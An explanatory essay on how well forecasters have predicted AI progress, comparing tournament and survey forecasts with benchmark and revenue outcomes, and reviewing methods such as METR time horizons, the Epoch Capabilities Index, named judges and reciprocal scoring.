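The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included 169 specialists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The table shows the probabilities that the specialists and the superforecasters had given to this outcome and three others. MATH is a set of competition problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

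| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event with a probability of 2.3 per cent should happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters judged badly. But they gave low probabilities to all four outcomes, each time expecting slower progress than occurred. The four outcomes are not independent, because faster improvement in language models affected them all, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

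The same people made the opposite mistake about green technology, so they were not simply cautious about every technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions. But the typical individual did no better than a formula that assumed no change, or one that continued the trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Combining forecasts helped considerably, though the groups' medians still did not beat the trend formula.

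### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, a survey collected forecasts for the year ahead from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
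| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | About 0.6% |

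On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. Someone who assumed no change from the latest scores would have missed by an average of 30 points. Forecasters therefore knew a good deal about how quickly the scores would rise, although they underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Some had expected companies not to report high scores, for fear of drawing attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

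The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the question's starting figure of $4.7 billion was outdated. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion a year. If forecasters had applied the same growth rate to the newer figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40 per cent of the error. The rest came from expecting slower growth than occurred. Some forecasters may also have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but there is little sign of this in their written explanations.

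The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in four areas. OpenAI raised its rating for cybersecurity, which forecasters had given a probability of 60 per cent, for autonomy (65 per cent) and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (30 per cent). The organisers had to void the question on the fourth area, persuasion, because OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025. A question about AI risk that relies on a company's definitions can't be settled if the company drops them.

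Even a numerical result can change after publication. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3 per cent and later corrected it to 72.6, which doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result covers only five of that benchmark's seven problems.

### Results from 2026

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with results up to October 2026, and most of the errors were again in the direction of slower progress.

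In 2025 the median specialist on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Models had solved 53 per cent by the end of 2025. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, which was higher than most, was 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The score had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

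Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline exaggerates this pattern, because a forecast that was too low can be proven wrong early, while one that was too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may still prove too high, but nobody could count it as a miss in October. The benchmark results are stronger evidence, since models passed several of the predicted scores a year or more early.

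The largest errors concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 came about 28 years before that date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* did better with a looser question, which also counted substantial help in solving such a problem. Its specialists' median forecast was a 60 per cent chance by 2040 and, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, a 20 per cent chance by 2030.

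Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. Todd attributes the error partly to expecting a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, which models already did well, and having a new idea.

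## Methods for forecasting AI while its targets are unsettled

People who have to plan for advanced AI can't wait for an agreed definition. They can forecast under several definitions at once, name a judge who will decide later whether the target has been met, forecast a quantity that somebody already measures, or define the target by its effects. When no outcome will arrive in time to be useful, they can score forecasters against one another instead. The evidence for these methods is uneven, and most of it comes from short-range forecasts.

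### Several definitions side by side

A forecaster can give a separate date for each definition in use. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, including the first system with a particular ability, the first effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

The spread between the dates forecast under different definitions is usually more useful than their average. A ministry planning a three-year training scheme can ignore the dispute over definitions if every date falls well after the scheme ends. If some dates fall before the end and others after it, the ministry has to decide which definition matters for the scheme.

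Asking one person about several definitions can also expose inconsistencies. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecasts for tasks and for occupations were 69 years apart, an inconsistency no respondent could notice because each saw only one of the two questions.

The spread is also a forecast, and it can be badly wrong. Turing allowed at least 52 years between two levels of conversational success that machines reached about ten years apart. But machine translation took about half a century to go from a rough reading of scientific Russian to human parity on isolated news sentences, so forecasters can't correct for the error by always narrowing the gap.

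Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes a proposal by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, to combine overlapping questions into one index. The index may reflect a vague concept better than any single question, but it takes more resources to produce, and forecasters can find a bundle of similar questions dull. It also hides how much the answers to those questions differ, unless the organisers publish them separately. There is little evidence that any of this makes the individual dates more accurate.

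### A judge named in advance

A forecaster can leave the definition partly open and name judges to decide whether the forecast came true. Open Philanthropy suggests writing down the reasoning behind the forecast, with examples of what would and wouldn't count, so that the judges know what the forecaster meant. They can then give a yes or no, or rate how accurate the forecast was. Using judges can be expensive, and the forecaster has to allow for the chance that a judge will be unwilling or unable to serve.

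The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses its own members as judges of whether AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecasts from spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that more than half of the panel's members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the experts' median date for that agreement is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

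The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel never agrees this century. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough because the published medians come from separate answers, and no single expert necessarily gave all of them.

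If each panelist has a fixed standard and votes yes once AI meets it, a majority forms at about the time AI satisfies the panelist with the median standard. The organisers could also ask when 10 per cent and 90 per cent of the panel will agree, which would give a range of qualifying dates as well as a single date.

In practice, panelists join, leave and change their standards. They also need a clear text to apply. The main text of the institute's article requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes it as outperforming the best humans on most non-physical work.

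Two historical disputes give some support for naming a judge, at least as a way to end arguments. The Aéro-Club de France settled the argument over Santos-Dumont's airship prize in about two weeks, while the Smithsonian and Orville Wright, who had no judge they both accepted, argued for 28 years. But a judge can only settle what has already happened, so forecasts of the date may still be wrong.

### A measured quantity and a separate argument about its meaning

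Forecasters can also predict a regularly published number, then argue separately about what a given value would mean. Most such forecasts in AI use one of two measures.

The research organisation METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success. Length means the time a skilled person would need, mostly on software tasks. METR fits a curve that can be written as

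P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If k is 1, the chance reaches 80 per cent only for tasks a quarter as long, so a system with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours has an 80 per cent horizon of two. Forecasts that don't mention the success rate can easily seem to conflict.

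The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates model abilities and benchmark difficulties together from a large table of scores. It assigns high ability to a model that does well on a benchmark where others fail, and high difficulty to a benchmark on which able models fail. Because many models have scores on more than one benchmark, the method can compare a model from years ago with a recent one even if they have no benchmark in common.

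The index needs two reference points, as a temperature scale does. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). A score has meaning only relative to other scores. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the main trade-off between the two measures is that a time horizon is easier to interpret, because it is expressed in human working time, while the index can draw on many more kinds of test.

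The index doesn't seem to depend much on which benchmarks Epoch AI chose. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with a measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Both measures consist of test scores, though, so their agreement can't show that either predicts what AI will do at work.

Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate it would reach 200 in about September 2028, but nobody knows what a system with that score could do.

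The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to supply the missing step. It forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and cut his estimate of the time horizon it would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four to seven months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by six to eleven months. His reinterpretation of the measurements could therefore account for a third to two thirds of the shift, without any change in the expected pace of progress.

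By August the group had largely lost confidence in that threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They first subtracted 1, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup. For example, an uplift of 1.5 becomes 0.5. Three doublings raise that to 4, which corresponds to an uplift of 5.

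Forecasters can predict test scores fairly well over a year, as the results for 2025 showed, but their forecasts can also go wrong quickly. In the spring 2026 survey, the panel's experts expected the best 80 per cent time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. The experts also expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Even if it doubled only once a year from METR's new result, it would reach eight hours in about September 2027.

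Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores don't settle when human-level AI will arrive. In the survey for 2025, people who expected it by 2030 forecast the scores about as accurately as people who expected it later, according to Epoch AI. Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because they disagree about how much the tests leave out. For example, benchmark tasks often come with quick, clear feedback that real research often lacks.

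ARC-AGI-3, an extreme case, consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the model scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). So a question about the first perfect score would have needed to specify the setup. Even a perfect score didn't settle when AI will match people in general, since well-informed people still gave dates more than ten years apart that month.

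Forecasters can also check a whole scenario against measurements. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's numbers with events and concluded that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58 to 66 per cent. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, so the result depended partly on how they averaged. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75 per cent.

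### A target defined by its effects

Many people care less about AI's abilities than about their effects, so a forecaster can forecast those effects directly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

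This avoids arguments about intelligence, but it doesn't fully pass the clairvoyance test. The clairvoyant could list every dismissal at every AI company, but no company will ever face exactly that choice, so somebody has to judge what a company would prefer.

Economic growth is easier to observe than a capability with no settled definition. "World output will grow by more than 10 per cent in a single year before 2040" is a clear forecast once the writer has named a source for the figures. But growth also depends on investment, regulation and adoption, so it could stay ordinary for years after the technology exists, as it did when factories electrified. Official statistics also arrive late, so a growth target gives poor warning.

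Questions about the share of work that machines have automated could miss much of the machines' effect. Sempere points out that businesses often design a different product that needs less labour instead of automating an existing job. For example, a restaurant might change its menu to suit its machines, and portable music players gave people another way to hear music without automating concerts.

Some recent evidence suggests that people can measure effects on AI research directly. Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

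METR's estimate is imprecise, however. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which roughly matches 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation for the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4, a wide range for the evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues' forecast. Even so, their previous model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November.

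Forecasts of effects often also come with a condition. Lifland and colleagues assume no "substantial deliberate slowdown". On 1 December, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over safety concerns and that OpenAI had called for slower development. If no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, people will have to argue over whether the delays were substantial enough to breach the forecast's condition.

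### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

Some questions won't resolve in time for anyone to learn from the answer. For these, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median. This gives forecasters a reason to work on the question and lets the organisers score each of them without waiting for the event.

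Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write 0, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone, so even the lazy answers are stable. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and all three expect careful work to lead to the same number, only the careful answer can win.

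The paper's model also covers a forecaster who cares about being right as well as about the prize. The best forecast to submit is a weighted average,

f = (αT + πG) / (α + π)

where T is the forecaster's own estimate, G is what the forecaster expects the others to say, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. If T and G are equal, honesty is the best policy. If a forecaster believes AGI by 2035 has a 70 per cent chance, expects the others to say 40 per cent, and weighs the prize three times as heavily as the truth, the best answer is 47.5 per cent.

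Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. This reply is harder to rely on for AGI, where skilled forecasters disagree widely and know it. A forecaster may also ignore useful information that the other team probably lacks. Larger teams would help, because if each of 50 people independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

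In the main test, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. Some could win a prize for coming close to the outcome, some for coming close to the forecasts of a group of 17 superforecasters, and some only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

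| How people could win a prize | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |

People who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts did about as well on the first measure as people scored on the outcome, and slightly worse on the second. Both groups clearly beat the lottery group.

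These results may not carry over to two teams of equals. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that participants could assume the panel they were predicting was better than they were, so its forecast was a good stand-in for the truth. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check, and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. In an experiment with a related method, players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and people paid a fixed fee were more honest.

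Karger and colleagues also had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimate how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams reached similar conclusions, but their agreement can't show that the forecasts were accurate, because nobody can observe what would have happened under policies governments didn't adopt. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using the method for long-range scenarios too, where the same difficulty applies.

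When a milestone is loosely defined, reciprocal scoring also rewards people for guessing how the other team interprets the definition. If that team has a strict idea of AGI, someone who prefers a lenient definition will score better by adopting the strict one. The two teams' forecasts may then converge without settling the dispute over the definition. The method suits questions whose meaning is clear but whose answer won't be known for a long time, such as the growth rate of the world economy in 2060.

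### Three forecasts from November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led several people to publish new forecasts in November 2026. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who earlier in the year had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, now expected it by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) then questioned Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects slower progress.

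| Forecaster | Target | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best humans without AI | "Likely", without a deliberate slowdown | In 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65%, depending on the author | Before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Not stated | Within a couple of years |
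| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | Not stated | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any expert | Over 50% | Before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% | Before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% | By 2040 |

The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is for automating AI research, while Erdil's date of 2040 is for automating everything, presumably including physical work. Someone could consistently hold both views, so the 13-year gap does not necessarily reflect a disagreement.

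Kokotajlo and Erdil's answers about an intelligence explosion show much better how far they disagree about pace, because they concern the same event and the same deadline. Erdil sees only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI speeding up AI research will produce an enormous burst of progress in the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance at 50 per cent or more, so their odds differ by a factor of at least four. Erdil traces the difference to one question, how far AI could speed up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power and little new data.

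Even this comparison is imperfect, because the event requires the AI to arise through an intelligence explosion. Erdil's probability for equally capable AI by any route must be at least as high, but the published figures don't show how much higher, if at all.

Patel's targets closely resemble the AI Futures Project's but aren't identical. For example, a company might prefer a million cheap AI researchers to its best people even if no single AI matched its best person. The difference in pace between the two forecasts can't be measured, because Patel gave no probabilities. A forecaster who put the chance of success at 55 per cent by the end of 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 could have written either one.

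People who use the same definition also disagree. Mowshowitz adopts the group's definition of a superhuman AI researcher but gives it somewhat less than an even chance of arriving in 2027. Within the group, estimates for AI better than top experts range from 35 to 65 per cent. Lifland and colleagues forecast the superhuman AI researcher by several methods and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of their simple extrapolations, which assume no further acceleration from AI, gave dates in the second half of 2027. The latest date came from extending the speed-up that researchers report in their own work. The earliest came from a fuller model, which includes the feedback from automation and which they had adjusted to match METR's estimate.

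### Whether AGI is a useful target

None of the targets in the November forecasts is called AGI, and some people think forecasters should drop the term. Others have tried to make it measurable. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They draw on a widely used theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and vision, and weight the domains equally. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 about 57 per cent.

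A straight line through those two scores would reach 100 per cent in about early 2029. But GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a system that still scored zero there would reach only 90 per cent even if it were perfect in the other nine domains. The date of reaching 100 per cent may therefore depend on a single unsolved problem, and the average reveals little about progress on it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare such a system to a person with amnesia.

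Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AGI as a milestone, rather than to how it is measured. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt that it worked and whose strategic effects were immediate. They expect no comparable moment for AI, because turning a capable model into products and reorganising work around it takes years or decades.

Supporters of a measurable definition can reply that a scale is useful even if nothing changes suddenly when a model reaches the top. A profile across ten domains shows which abilities a model lacks, and because the scale was published in advance, critics can't easily raise the standard after a model meets it. Hendrycks and colleagues also use separate terms for AI that can automate AI research and AI that can replace workers, so they don't claim that either follows automatically from AGI.

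Narayanan and Kapoor's best response is that this separation supports their case, because if the important effects have their own thresholds, planners should forecast those. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and mathematicians had to deal with the consequences whether or not the agents would have passed as well-educated adults.

The strongest challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's view comes from people who hardly use the word AGI. The AI Futures Project expects a sudden change if AI becomes able to do all AI research, because it could then speed up the development of its own successors. METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that some of this feedback has begun. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster progress on well-scoped tasks inside one company is far from a transformed economy. The two sides could test this without agreeing on a definition of AGI, by forecasting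 how many years will pass between the automation of AI research and a doubling of productivity growth.
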